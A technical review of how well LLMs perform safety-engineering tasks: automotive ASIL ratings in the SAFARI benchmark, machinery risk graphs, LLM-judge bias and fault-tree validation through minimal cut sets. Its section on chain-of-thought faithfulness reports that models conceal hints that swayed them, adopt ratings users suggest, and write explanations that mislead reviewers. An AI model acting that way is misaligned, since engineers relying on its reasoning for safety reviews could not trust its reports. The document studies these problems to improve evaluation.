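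*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews several other known weaknesses of LLM judges, including position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the order. This should matter little in SAFARI, because the judge scores a description against a reference and does not choose between two. Verbosity bias, which *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes as a tendency to give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, is more of a concern. The most common fault in SAFARI's descriptions was missing context, so a longer description may actually be better, and it is difficult to tell whether a higher score reflects quality or only length.

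Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs, deserves the most attention. SAFARI's judge is one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the models it marks include Qwen models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) is about preference within model families, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) is about self-preference in medical evaluation.

A high correlation with engineers' scores does not rule out such a bias. If engineers give three descriptions 2, 3 and 4 points and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though the judge scores every description one point too high. A smaller error that affects only one model family matters more, because it can change the ranking. If engineers would give a Qwen model 3.4 on average and a rival 3.6, a judge that adds 0.3 to Qwen's descriptions puts Qwen ahead, while the correlation over all the outputs hardly changes.

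The judge can be tested for bias by subtracting the engineers' score from the judge's for each output, then comparing the average difference for Qwen with that for the other models. The 180 outputs would allow a first attempt, though spread evenly over nine models they come to 20 each, which is enough to reveal a large bias but probably not one of a few tenths of a point. Marking every output again with a judge from another company would be a useful second check.

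The engineers' scores on the 180 outputs are better evidence of how far to trust SAFARI's judge than anything in the general literature. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews that literature and finds that, in subjective domains, well-prompted LLM judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. This is a reason to trust LLM judges more, but much of the evidence comes from rating chat answers and generated text, where ordinary readers can tell what is good. Judging whether a description of a runaway car has kept the facts that matter takes specialist knowledge, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* rates LLM judges as "variable" in specialised domains and human experts as high.

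The judge does not affect the ASIL results, including the 0.261 and the figures on wrongly assigned QM, because those results come from comparing labels.

### Did the models have the same facts as the experts?

Wu and colleagues read a sample of errors and found that the models often described the malfunction and the collision but left out circumstances such as a curve, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the position of other traffic. In one example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road behind another car doing 20 km/h. The two are further apart than the safe distance, and the entry also gives a figure of 33 metres. In the experts' reference, the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and rear-ends the vehicle ahead.

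Part of the criticism is fair, because the scenario includes the distance and the model omitted it. But the scenario as printed does not mention the slope, and no model could infer it. If the prompt contained only the printed text, the judge compared the model's description with a reference that included a fact the model was never given.

The prompt may well have contained more than the printed example. The simple rules use weather, visibility and whether anyone is driving, none of which appears in the example, so the full records evidently hold other fields. One of them could describe the shape of the road, which would explain why the model used the word "straight" when the printed scenario doesn't. If that field said "straight, downhill", the model left out the slope and the criticism stands. If there was no such field, the model made up "straight" and the experts' reference took the slope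 from some other source.

The dataset is public, so anyone can settle this by checking whether each fact in the reference descriptions appears in the fields that the models received. Models should not be marked down for omitting facts they were not given. Scores for the first task would then rise, slightly or by a lot, depending on how many references contain such facts.

The same question matters more for the risk ratings. Experts who knew about a slope, or about the greatest torque that this motor can produce, would have used that knowledge when they judged controllability. NHTSA's example of the driven axle shows that one such fact can change the ASIL by a level. Removing the identifying details from company records may also have removed some such facts. Where that happened, a model could reason perfectly from the scenario and still miss the label, and no future model could fix this.

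### One malfunction, no ASIL D

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAFARI covers only one kind of malfunction, unwanted acceleration. NHTSA's study of one subsystem identified seven hazards, including movement in the wrong direction, loss of drive power and electric shock. Some of these require quite different knowledge to rate. For electric shock, the analysts had to set aside the variables they had used to describe traffic and write new situations, such as first responders working around exposed high-voltage parts after a crash. A model's score on unwanted acceleration is therefore weak evidence of how well it would rate the risk of electric shock.

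SAFARI has no ASIL D cases, which seems odd because NHTSA rated uncontrolled propulsion D. The companies' records may cover lower speeds or motors with less torque, or their engineers may expect more of the driver. A model that answers D in SAFARI is therefore always wrong. A model that has learned from public documents that runaway acceleration is an ASIL D hazard would overrate many of these cases, though the solved examples in the few-shot prompt might correct this. The benchmark also cannot measure the error that would worry a carmaker most, which is rating an ASIL D event as QM.

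The uneven mix of labels has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues defend it as reflecting real industrial practice and leave the problem of imbalance open. The mix is reasonable for estimating how often a tool would be wrong in everyday use, but less helpful for estimating how often it would miss a severe event, because the small number of severe cases makes that estimate uncertain. With 50 severe cases and 10 misses, for example, the estimated miss rate of 20% has a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. An evaluator interested in dangerous errors would do better to collect extra severe cases and report them separately.

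Models stronger than GPT-5.5 have come out since and may well do better on SAFARI. Better reasoning should help most when the scenario contains everything needed to rate the risk, such as the driver's reaction time and the distance to a pedestrian. It can't make up for a missing slope or a company's unwritten convention. A higher score could also come from later models having trained on the cases and their labels, which are now on the internet. A company could avoid that problem by testing a new model on its own unpublished HARA records and comparing it with the same simple rules.

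## Does the model's stated reasoning follow the standard and lead to its answer?

SAFARI scores the three classes behind an ASIL, but not the model's written justification for them. Engineers rely on that justification when they review a draft. An engineer who reads "C1, because the driver has room to brake" will check that reason and, if it holds, probably accept the rating. Reviewing this way is sensible only if the reason follows the standard and the rating depends on it.

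Reasoning fidelity therefore comes down to three properties, each of which needs its own test:

- Every step agrees with the prescribed method, including the standard's definitions of its terms.
- The stated steps determine the answer. They imply the rating, and the model would have given a different rating if they had come out differently.
- The answer survives rewording, and it changes when a relevant fact changes.

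### A task with one right answer

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2025 study of machinery under ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. One such part might shut down a boiler's furnace when the pressure gets too high. The standard assigns this safety function a Required Performance Level (PLr), from a (lowest) to e (highest), according to how much risk it has to remove. Engineers find the PLr by making three choices:

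- Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for a serious injury or death.
- Frequency is F1 if people are seldom or briefly exposed and F2 if they are exposed often or for long. Entering the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes counts as F2.
- Possibility of avoidance is P1 if a person could avoid the harm under certain conditions and P2 if that is scarcely possible.

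The standard draws these choices as a branching diagram, the risk graph, which fits in a small table:

| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a | b | b | c |
| S2 | c | d | d | e |

S2 adds two levels to the lowest rating, and F2 and P2 add one each. In an example from the study's dataset, an electric arc may burn maintenance staff who set up or program a machine. The injury is slight (S1), the staff are seldom exposed to the arc (F1), and they could hardly avoid it (P2), so the PLr is b. A model that wrongly chose F2 and P1 would also answer b.

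The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. Each model rated 100 scenarios in the standard's own phrasing and 100 that a functional-safety engineer had written in ordinary workshop language. The simplest of the six prompts contained only the scenario. The others added the standard's rules, step-by-step instructions, or both, and two of those with rules also included similar past cases from a database. The study ran each combination several times, with the models' randomness turned off where the provider allowed it.

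With the rules in the prompt, all six models rated at least 99% of the standard-phrased scenarios correctly. With step-by-step instructions but no rules, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. The step-by-step prompt took the models through the three choices but left out the risk graph, so the low scores could reflect errors in recalling the graph rather than in judging the hazards.

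The rules also produced perfect recall on class e, the hazards where a missed rating matters most, while the bare scenario and the step-by-step instructions alone led to some misses. This is encouraging but rests on few cases. If the scenarios were spread evenly over the eight combinations in the table, only about 12 of the 100 would be class e. A model that finds all 12 could still have a true miss rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. Rerunning the same 12 shows whether the answers are stable but adds no new hazards.

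Accuracy fell more when the engineer reworded the scenarios to avoid the standard's phrases and imply the choices through details such as "limited clearance and delayed stop reachability". Without the rules, it dropped by up to 30 percentage points, and several models given only the scenario were right about 55% to 60% of the time. With the rules, the models regained most of the lost accuracy, and recall on class e stayed near perfect.

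These figures are averages over each set, which can hide changes in individual answers. A tool that gets 90 of 100 scenarios right in each phrasing may have changed its answer on as many as 20. Comparing the tool's answer to each scenario with its answer to the reworded version tests for this directly.

### Where the steps went wrong

The study looked most closely at the steps when it compared two prompts on the engineer's scenarios. Both contained the rules and similar past cases, but only one asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the request for reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the reverse:

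| Model | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 |

Across 600 pairs of answers, reasoning made 19 correct answers wrong and 11 wrong answers correct. This was a small net loss overall, although o3-mini clearly gained. Reasoning also slowed Gemini from 4 seconds per case to about 78.

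The most common mistake was choosing P2 where P1 was correct, which the study calls "P-inflation". One scenario, involving splashes of liquid metal, has a PLr of d, but DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini both rated it e. Their stated reason was that workers do not always wear their protective equipment and so could scarcely avoid the harm. This reason is not valid under ISO 13849-1, where avoidance depends on the task itself, for instance how fast the danger develops and how much warning a person gets. The retrieved past cases contained the words "scarcely possible", and the models seem to have copied the phrase and then produced a justification for it.

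A less common mistake, "F-drift", has the same cause. Past cases that mentioned frequent or continuous exposure led models to choose F2 for a worker who was seldom exposed.

The study includes summaries of 22 of these reasoning traces, 11 that ended in a wrong answer and 11 in a right one. In all 11 wrong ones, the model chose P2 and gave an answer one level too high. Applying the risk graph to the stated choices gives the model's answer in 21 of the 22, so the models rarely misread the table once they had it.

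The exception is o3-mini's trace for a noise hazard, which the study counts as a repaired answer. The trace lists S2, F1 and P1, which lead to c, but the model answered d, the correct rating. Unless the printed summary has an error, the model gave the right answer after reasoning that leads to a different one. In another repaired answer, o4-mini chose P1 because suitable footwear makes the harm avoidable. If inconsistent use of protective equipment cannot justify P2, wearing it probably should not justify P1.

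Those two cases would pass any check of the final rating. We don't know how common such cases are, because the study examined steps where the two prompts disagreed and did not score the steps across all the scenarios. It recommends that later work do so.

### Why machines look easy and cars do not

The 99% accuracy is far above the best macro-F1 for the ASIL in SAFARI, which was 0.261. Both tasks use three ratings and a table, and both were tested on recent models, but they differ in what the model has to work out. The standard-phrased machinery scenarios describe each choice in nearly the same words as the risk graph, so the model only has to recognise three phrases and look up a letter. A program computed the correct PLr from those choices. In SAFARI, Wu and colleagues gave the models speeds, positions and weather, and engineers had judged what these meant for the driver's chance of avoiding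 the collision.

The engineer-written scenarios are an intermediate case because the text implies the choices without naming them, but the correct choices were still fixed before the engineer wrote the description. In real projects the description comes first, and people may disagree about which choice it supports. The 99% figure is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a risk graph to hazards that someone has already classified, but weak evidence that it could classify them itself.

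Asking for written reasoning didn't help with the cars either. In Wu and colleagues' study, the prompt that asked for reasoning led to many more events wrongly rated QM. A lack of examples can't explain this, because both prompts included the same three solved cases. Reasoning pushed the machinery ratings up but the car ratings down, so an engineer can't assume that a model that reasons at length will err on the side of caution.

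### Single steps and whole chains

A model can do well on each step of a method and still fail to put the steps together. *LLM-based HSE Compliance Assessment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with HSE-Bench, a set of 1,020 multiple-choice questions on health, safety and environmental rules. GPT-4o wrote the questions from regulations, court cases, safety exams and fieldwork videos, and two experts checked each one. The questions follow four steps from legal training: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts, and drawing the conclusion.

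Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 91% and 97% on each step separately. Its accuracy fell to 68% when Wang and colleagues combined the four steps for the same scenario into one question, where the reasoning in one option was correct throughout and the other three options contained one or two errors. If Claude's errors on the four steps were independent, it would get all four right about 77% of the time, so most of the fall is to be expected from combining the steps. The rest may come from the harder format, which can require finding a single flaw in a long option. A vendor who quotes accuracy per step is therefore giving a higher figure than the model's accuracy on all four steps together.

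Wang and colleagues also removed the answer options and had the models write freely. Scores dropped from about 90% to about 70%, which the researchers take as a sign that models match the wording of the question to the options instead of reasoning from the rules. But the first score measures accuracy, while the second is based on how similar an older language model judged the free answer to be to each option. Similarity is as poor a guide to correctness here as it was for the HAZOP worksheets. Having experts mark the free answers would have given a fairer comparison.

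Without options, the models did worst at recalling the rule, a step they can skip when the prompt includes the rule. This fits the machinery results well. Chain-of-thought prompting again brought no clear gain. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% with it and 89.8% without it.

Models score higher on broader engineering benchmarks, but these provide less information about reasoning. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) presents 57,750 questions from nine fields, including chemical engineering and fire science. GPT-5 averaged 4.48 out of 5 on a sample of more than 5,000. However, GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and reference answers, three other LLMs did the marking, and no human verified the answers.

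Naser and colleagues estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers contain invented facts, because the three strongest models scored poorly on only that share of questions. The estimate assumes that strong models would answer differently from a wrong reference. If they make the same error, they score well and the error goes undetected. This is a particular concern for GPT-5, which comes from the same company as the model that wrote the reference answers. The markers also gave each answer one overall score, so an answer with a correct result but a faulty derivation could still score well. Naser and colleagues say the benchmark should not be used to claim safety certification.

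### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

The discussion so far covers only the content of the model's reasoning steps. Researchers use the term "chain-of-thought faithfulness" for whether those steps played any part in producing the answer. A common way to test it is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the hint influenced the model, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

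*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact percentages are uncertain because three automatic methods of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

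Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user, a lower rate than for most other hints. Such hints are common in safety work. An engineer might paste in last year's rating or write "we think this is QM", and the model could adopt that rating and justify it with a paragraph about alert drivers. Young also searched for keywords and found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the working text that models produce before they answer, but in only 28.6% of the answers, so a company that files only the answer would lose most of these mentions.

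Written reasoning seems to matter more on hard questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On questions that mainly require recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text showed any sign of it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer developed together with its written reasoning. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller in GPT-OSS, the other large model they tested.

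By analogy, a model given "seldom", "slight" and "scarcely possible" may settle on b at once and write the steps afterwards. The steps would still be a useful record to check, but they would not be evidence of how the model reached b. Judging whether a driver can avoid a pedestrian probably takes more reasoning, so the written steps may be better evidence there. This is a guess, because Boppana and colleagues did not test safety ratings.

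There is also evidence in favour of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of slightly different cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Other LLMs then predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

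gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some access to its own criteria.

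But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong. In a hazard table with 400 explained ratings, 5% would be 20 explanations that mislead the reviewer, and nothing in the text would show which ones they were. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) warns that well-structured and persuasive reasoning can make errors harder for users to spot.

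### A small paired test

A company can test for sensitivity and stability itself, without access to the model's internals. It needs a base scenario, a set of versions that each differ from it in a known way, and an expected rating for each version, decided before running the tool on any of them.

For example, a technician reaches into a packaging machine about once a month to clear a jammed carton, and a moving arm could crush their hand against the frame. The arm takes four seconds to close the gap, in plain view. The possible injury is serious (S2), exposure is infrequent (F1) and avoidance is possible (P1), so the required performance level (PLr) is c.

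| Change to the scenario | What should change | Expected PLr |
|---|---|---|
| The arm closes the gap in a fifth of a second | P1 to P2 | d |
| The technician clears a jam every ten minutes | F1 to F2 | d |
| The arm is padded and too weak to do more than bruise | S2 to S1 | a |
| The arm is fast and jams occur every ten minutes | F and P | e |
| The technician often forgets to wear gloves | nothing | c |
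| The machine is yellow | nothing | c |
| The same facts in different words | nothing | c |

The gloves are included to catch the mistake two models made with the liquid metal. A tool passes a pair only if the right parameter changes and the others stay the same. Results for changes that matter should be kept separate from results for changes that don't, because a tool that always answers c would pass all three bottom rows and none of the top four.

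Single runs are not enough, because the same model can give different answers and different explanations for identical input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, makes this point about faithfulness tests in general. Suppose a tool answers c 80% of the time and d 20% of the time, whatever the arm does. It will produce the expected change from c to d by chance in 16% of pairs of single runs. Five runs of each version would expose most such tools.

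The evaluator can also ask the tool which single change would raise its rating, then make that change and check whether the rating rises. If the tool's explanation gives the arm's speed as the deciding factor but the rating is the same for a fast arm, the explanation is false. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test and also measures how small the proposed change is and whether it matches the evidence that people consider relevant.

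Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that vary one thing at a time, because such tests miss how facts combine. The row with two changes partly addresses this criticism. They also warn against artificial edits that produce cases nobody would meet in practice, so an engineer who knows the machine should write the versions.

The same design works for car hazards, but the evaluator can predict only which way the rating should not move. Experts should all agree that moving a pedestrian from 33 metres ahead to 15 metres cannot make an event easier to control, even if they may disagree about whether the event at 33 metres is C1 or C2. At 40 km/h the car covers 15 metres before a typical driver has touched the brake. An evaluator can therefore count how often the tool's rating moves the wrong way without first deciding the right rating. This avoids the disagreement over controllability that makes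 SAFARI's labels hard to interpret, though a tool could pass and still rate every event one class too low.

### Leaving the table to ordinary code

The three choices determine the PLr or the ASIL through a table, and a few lines of ordinary code can look it up without error. The code is easy to verify because the machinery graph has only 8 combinations of inputs and the ASIL table has 36, plus the rule for zeros. The machinery study recommends that the model extract the parameters and a program compute the rating. Young describes a more general version by Lyu and colleagues, in which the model translates a question into a program and the program produces the answer, so the steps determine the answer by construction. Young points out that this approach fails when the reasoning is too open-ended to translate. Judging a driver's chance to brake is probably too open-ended.

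Using code to read the graph may improve accuracy only slightly. In the printed machinery traces, the models nearly always read the graph correctly, and their errors were in the choice of P, so code would not have corrected them. Code would help more when a model has to remember the table, as Claude Opus 4.1 may have had to when it scored 40%.

A model can also start from an answer and choose parameters to match. If it starts from d, it can choose S2, F2 and P1, and the code will return d. Asking about each parameter in a separate prompt that leaves out the graph would make this harder. It is unclear whether the model would remain as accurate, because the rules that worked so well in the machinery study included both the parameter definitions and the graph.

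There is still a strong case for computing the rating in code, mainly because only the parameters are then open to dispute. But the computed rating should not silently replace the model's own. For o3-mini's noise hazard, the stated parameters lead to c, one level below the correct d, so a tool that kept only the computed rating would have underrated the hazard. If the tool also keeps the model's rating of d, the mismatch is an easy way to flag the row for an engineer to review.

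## How can the logic of an AI-generated fault tree be checked?

Ordinary code can check more of a fault tree than of most safety documents because the tree is a logical formula. It can work out which combinations of failures lead to the top event and compare them with the combinations in a tree that experts made for the same system.

### Two drawings with the same meaning

In an example from Kim and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a reactor's auxiliary cooling system has two redundant trains, each with a pump (PA or PB) and a heat exchanger (HA or HB). The system fails only if both trains fail.

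One engineer might draw this as an AND gate over two OR gates, one for each train. Another might list the fatal pairs and draw an OR gate over four AND gates. The first tree has three gates and the second has five, and even their top gates differ. Yet multiplying out the first formula gives the second:

(PA or HA) and (PB or HB) = (PA and PB) or (PA and HB) or (HA and PB) or (HA and HB)

A gate-by-gate comparison of the drawings would show little agreement. The four pairs on the right are the tree's minimal cut sets. Losing PA, PB and HA together would also stop the cooling, but that combination is not minimal because losing the two pumps is enough. Every tree made of AND and OR gates has exactly one list of minimal cut sets, so two trees built from the same basic events are equivalent if and only if their lists match. Reducing a tree to this list is the qualitative part of the analysis,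 as *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains, and estimating the probability of the top event is the quantitative part.

### The Idaho method

Kim and colleagues do not let the LLM draw the tree straight from the system description. They build it in stages:

1. The LLM extracts the functions, configurations, systems and components. Here the function is removing decay heat, the configuration is two redundant trains, and the components are the pumps and heat exchangers.
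2. It links these entries, so that each component leads up to the function it serves.
3. It selects failure modes for each component from a fixed list drawn from existing fault trees. A pump, for example, can fail to start or fail to run.
4. It standardises the names, using a database of synonyms and equipment tags.
5. An analyst reviews the result, called a schema, and can include, exclude or flag each entry, correct links and add missing components.
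6. Conversion rules turn the approved schema into a fault tree.

The review is well timed, because a missing heat exchanger is easier to notice in a list of components than among hundreds of gates. The fixed list of failure modes keeps the wording consistent, but it may lack failures specific to a new design. This matters for advanced reactors because they have new features that affect the safety analysis (Yadav, 2026, *Generative AI Agentic Architecture for Nuclear Safety Analysis*).

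To validate the finished tree, Kim and colleagues standardise the event names in both trees, generate each tree's minimal cut sets and look for exact matches between them. They use the matches to calculate precision, recall and F1. For each cut set without a match, they find the closest counterpart by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of events the two sets share divided by the number of distinct events across both. This does not change the scores, but it helps an analyst find the cause of a mismatch.

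Kim and colleagues propose this measure but report no scores and leave case studies to future work. Slides that co-author Yadav presented at the same conference in July 2026 also list rigorous validation of fault trees as future work.

### Turning "must work" into "can fail"

The last stage of the method is easy to get wrong because system descriptions usually state what has to work, while a fault tree shows what can fail, so AND and OR gates have to be swapped. A train works only if its pump and heat exchanger both work, so it fails if either fails, which calls for an OR gate. Cooling continues if either train works, so it stops only if both fail, which calls for an AND gate.

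Early models often got this logic wrong. For *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) built a custom version of GPT-4 and ran it 15 to 20 times on each of four short system descriptions. One described an aircraft cabin with two air-conditioning packs that both had to work, so losing either pack would cause the failure. This calls for an OR gate, but the tool always used an AND gate, even though it also wrote, correctly, that both packs were needed. Clegg and colleagues suspect that the word "BOTH" in the description caused this error. The tool made the opposite mistake with two gas sensors, always using an OR gate although both sensors had to fail to cause the failure.

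A tree usually took 5 to 10 rounds of correction and could still be wrong afterwards. Even so, most users in the research group preferred correcting the tool's drafts to doing all the work by hand. Clegg and colleagues warn that someone who did not already know the system would find it hard to trust the analysis.

An engineer can't safely rely on the chatbot to check its own tree either. Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), in *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs two of its three components. Such a system fails when any two components fail, so it has three cut sets, but Copilot's tree had only two. When they asked Copilot to compare the tree with the description, it found no error. It found the missing pair only after they changed "two out of three" to "any two out of three". They add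 in a footnote that newer models solved all the paper's examples at the first attempt.

The two-out-of-three system is also a poor test of whether a model can swap the gates. The system works if any two components work and fails if any two fail, so a model that copied the success logic unchanged would still get the right tree. A system that needs any two of its four components is a better test. It fails when any three components fail, which gives four cut sets of three events each. A model that did not convert the logic would list six pairs instead.

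### What the scores reveal

The two cooling trains can illustrate how the Idaho measure behaves, using hypothetical figures. Suppose each component fails independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability that both components in a given pair fail is then one in a million, and the probability that the whole system fails is about four in a million.

| Generated tree | Its minimal cut sets | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated probability of failure |
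|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | PA+PB, PA+HB, HA+PB, HA+HB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 in a million |
| HB left out | PA+PB, HA+PB | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 in a million |
| OR instead of AND at the top | PA, HA, PB, HB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 in a thousand |
| AND instead of OR in train A | PA+HA+PB, PA+HA+HB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 in a billion |

Leaving out one of the four components removes half of the cut sets, and a single wrong gate removes all of them. Losing them all is reasonable because the tree then describes a different system.

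The two wrong gates both score zero, but their consequences are very different. The OR gate at the top makes the risk look 1,000 times too high, and an engineer would probably notice that the tree shows a single pump failure stopping all the cooling. The AND gate inside train A makes the risk look 2,000 times too low, yet this more dangerous tree has the higher Jaccard similarity. Its set PA+HA+PB shares two of three events with the correct set PA+PB, a similarity of 0.67, while the set PA from the OR gate tree has a similarity of 0.5. Jaccard similarity helps to locate a mistake, but it does not measure how serious it is.

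Exact matching also requires both trees to use the same level of detail. Suppose the experts use one event for "pump fails" and the model splits it into "fails to start" and "fails to run". The model's tree then has nine cut sets, and only HA+HB matches one of the experts' four. Recall falls to 0.25 and precision to 0.11, even though the logic is correct. An evaluator has to merge the finer events before comparing the trees.

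### Weighting cut sets by probability

Now suppose that both trains depend on one power supply, which fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It is ten times more reliable than any other component, but its failure stops both trains, so it forms a cut set by itself. The correct tree now has five cut sets:

| Cut set | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 100 in a million | 96% |
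| Each of the four pairs | 1 in a million | 1% |

A tree that omits the supply but includes all four pairs has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, yet it misses about 96% of the risk. A tree with only the supply covers that 96% but has a recall of 0.2.

Cut sets therefore need weighting by probability. A simple version of recall does this:

weighted recall = probability of the reference cut sets found ÷ probability of all reference cut sets

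The probabilities here are sums over the cut sets, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. The tree without the supply scores 4 ÷ 104, or about 0.04.

Reliability engineers already use a similar quantity, Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the share of the risk that involves a particular failure. Weglian (2026) explains it in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute. An engineer calculates it by setting the failure's probability to zero and measuring how far the total risk falls. Weglian's example also has five cut sets, one of which is a single failure. The top event has a probability of 1.01 in 100, which drops to 1.03 in 10,000 if that failure cannot happen. A generated tree that omitted this cut set would again have a recall of 0.8, but would miss about 99% of the risk.

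The plain scores are still useful beside the weighted ones, because weighted scores depend on failure probabilities that may be poor estimates, especially for a new design. A cut set that looks negligible may matter once someone corrects a probability. Extra cut sets need a separate check, since weighted recall does not penalise them. For large trees, software lists only the cut sets above a chosen probability, so an evaluator should use the same cut-off and failure data for both trees. Otherwise, some cut sets will appear to be missing only because they fell below the cut-off.

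Inconsistent naming can also hide a shared supply. If the model labels it "480 V bus" in train A and "power supply" in train B, the single failure drops off the list and the estimated probability falls from 104 in a million to about 4.4 in a million. Standardising the names before the comparison would repair this error and give the tree a perfect score. That is fair only if the engineers also use the repaired tree. If they load the original into their risk software, the score overstates the quality of the tree they rely on.

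Other common causes are harder to find because they do not correspond to a part on the drawing. Suppose one pump failure in 20 comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps. The probability of losing both is then about 50 in a million instead of one in a million. A tree that treats the pumps as independent would still give the lower figure, even if it included every component.

### Matching totals and matching structure

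The best published result is in *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a study from Chung-Ang University in Seoul. It used a GPT-based model to build the fault tree for the auxiliary feedwater system of an OPR1000, a Korean reactor design. In each of 20 independent sessions, the tree loaded into commercial risk software without errors and had the same top-event probability (1.450 × 10⁻⁵) and number of minimal cut sets (6,184) as the experts' tree.

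This is strong evidence, though the inputs made the task easier. The model received the piping diagram, a written description, a list of failure modes, the failure probabilities and the groups of components that share common causes of failure. It also had a rule that components in series go under an OR gate and parallel ones under an AND gate. It still had to find the components on the diagram and organise them into a tree. Kim and Kim acknowledge that ambiguous descriptions or incomplete lists of failure modes would carry over into the result.

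Kim and Kim report the number of cut sets but not a set-by-set comparison, and the totals can match even when some of the sets are wrong. If a model assigned heat exchanger B to train A and heat exchanger A to train B, the cooling example would still have four cut sets and a probability of four in a million, but only two of the four pairs would be right. This mistake is plausible because redundant trains often contain identical parts with identical failure probabilities. Kim and Kim also found that the structure of the trees was consistent, which makes the mistake less likely here. The software already holds both trees, so a set-by-set comparison should be easy. *Fault Tree Automation Through a Constraint-Driven Large Language Model*, an abstract by Kim and Kim on the same work, describes expert-level accuracy on several nuclear systems but does not include the scores.

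Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026), researchers at the University of Maryland and the company DML, compared structure instead. In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, they used an LLM to model the emergency coolant injection system of Millstone Point Unit 1, a closed US reactor. Like a fault tree, their model uses AND and OR gates, but here the gates connect the system's goals to the components that must work.

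In five runs, the LLM found every goal, function and subfunction and missed only about one to three components per run. It was less reliable on the gates between subfunctions and components, getting 88.9% to 96.3% of them right, which is consistent with one to three wrong gates out of 27. As the cooling example shows, one wrong gate can change the estimated risk a thousandfold, so even 96% accuracy may not be good enough.

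Marandi and colleagues combine all the errors into an "integrity score" out of 100. The score averaged 90.4 when the LLM expanded one item at a time and 86.4 when it expanded 15 at a time. However, changing a penalty setting in the formula from 0.4 to 0.6 raised the average for another batch size from 86.5 to 90.7, even though the underlying models stayed the same. The score can be used to rank versions of one tool under fixed settings, but a score of 90 means little by itself. Marandi and colleagues recognise that similar structure does not guarantee the same logic and recommend comparing cut sets in future work. They add that experts would still have to check the functions, because cut sets contain only component failures.

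### Reading a tree is a different skill

A model might use fault trees well but be unable to build them, or the reverse. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use an existing tree to guide repairs. The model receives a correct tree and questions a simulated user to find out which parts have failed. The user gives vague answers and, partway through, corrects an earlier statement. To pass, the model must find all the faults and propose the right repairs.

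The benchmark has 3,130 cases based on 126 trees that average 140 nodes each. On a sample of 372 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most (53.8%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (53.0%) and GPT-5 (50.3%). Gemini solved about 70% of the cases with one or two faults but only 41% of those with five or more.

For four of the five models tested, the most common mistakes were in planning, such as asking again about a fault the user had already ruled out. Misreading the tree's structure accounted for only 7% to 16% of the mistakes. The low scores therefore mostly reflect difficulty with long conversations and are weak evidence about whether a model can construct or check failure logic. The data are also partly synthetic. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the trees, following three examples by experts, and experts then reviewed them.

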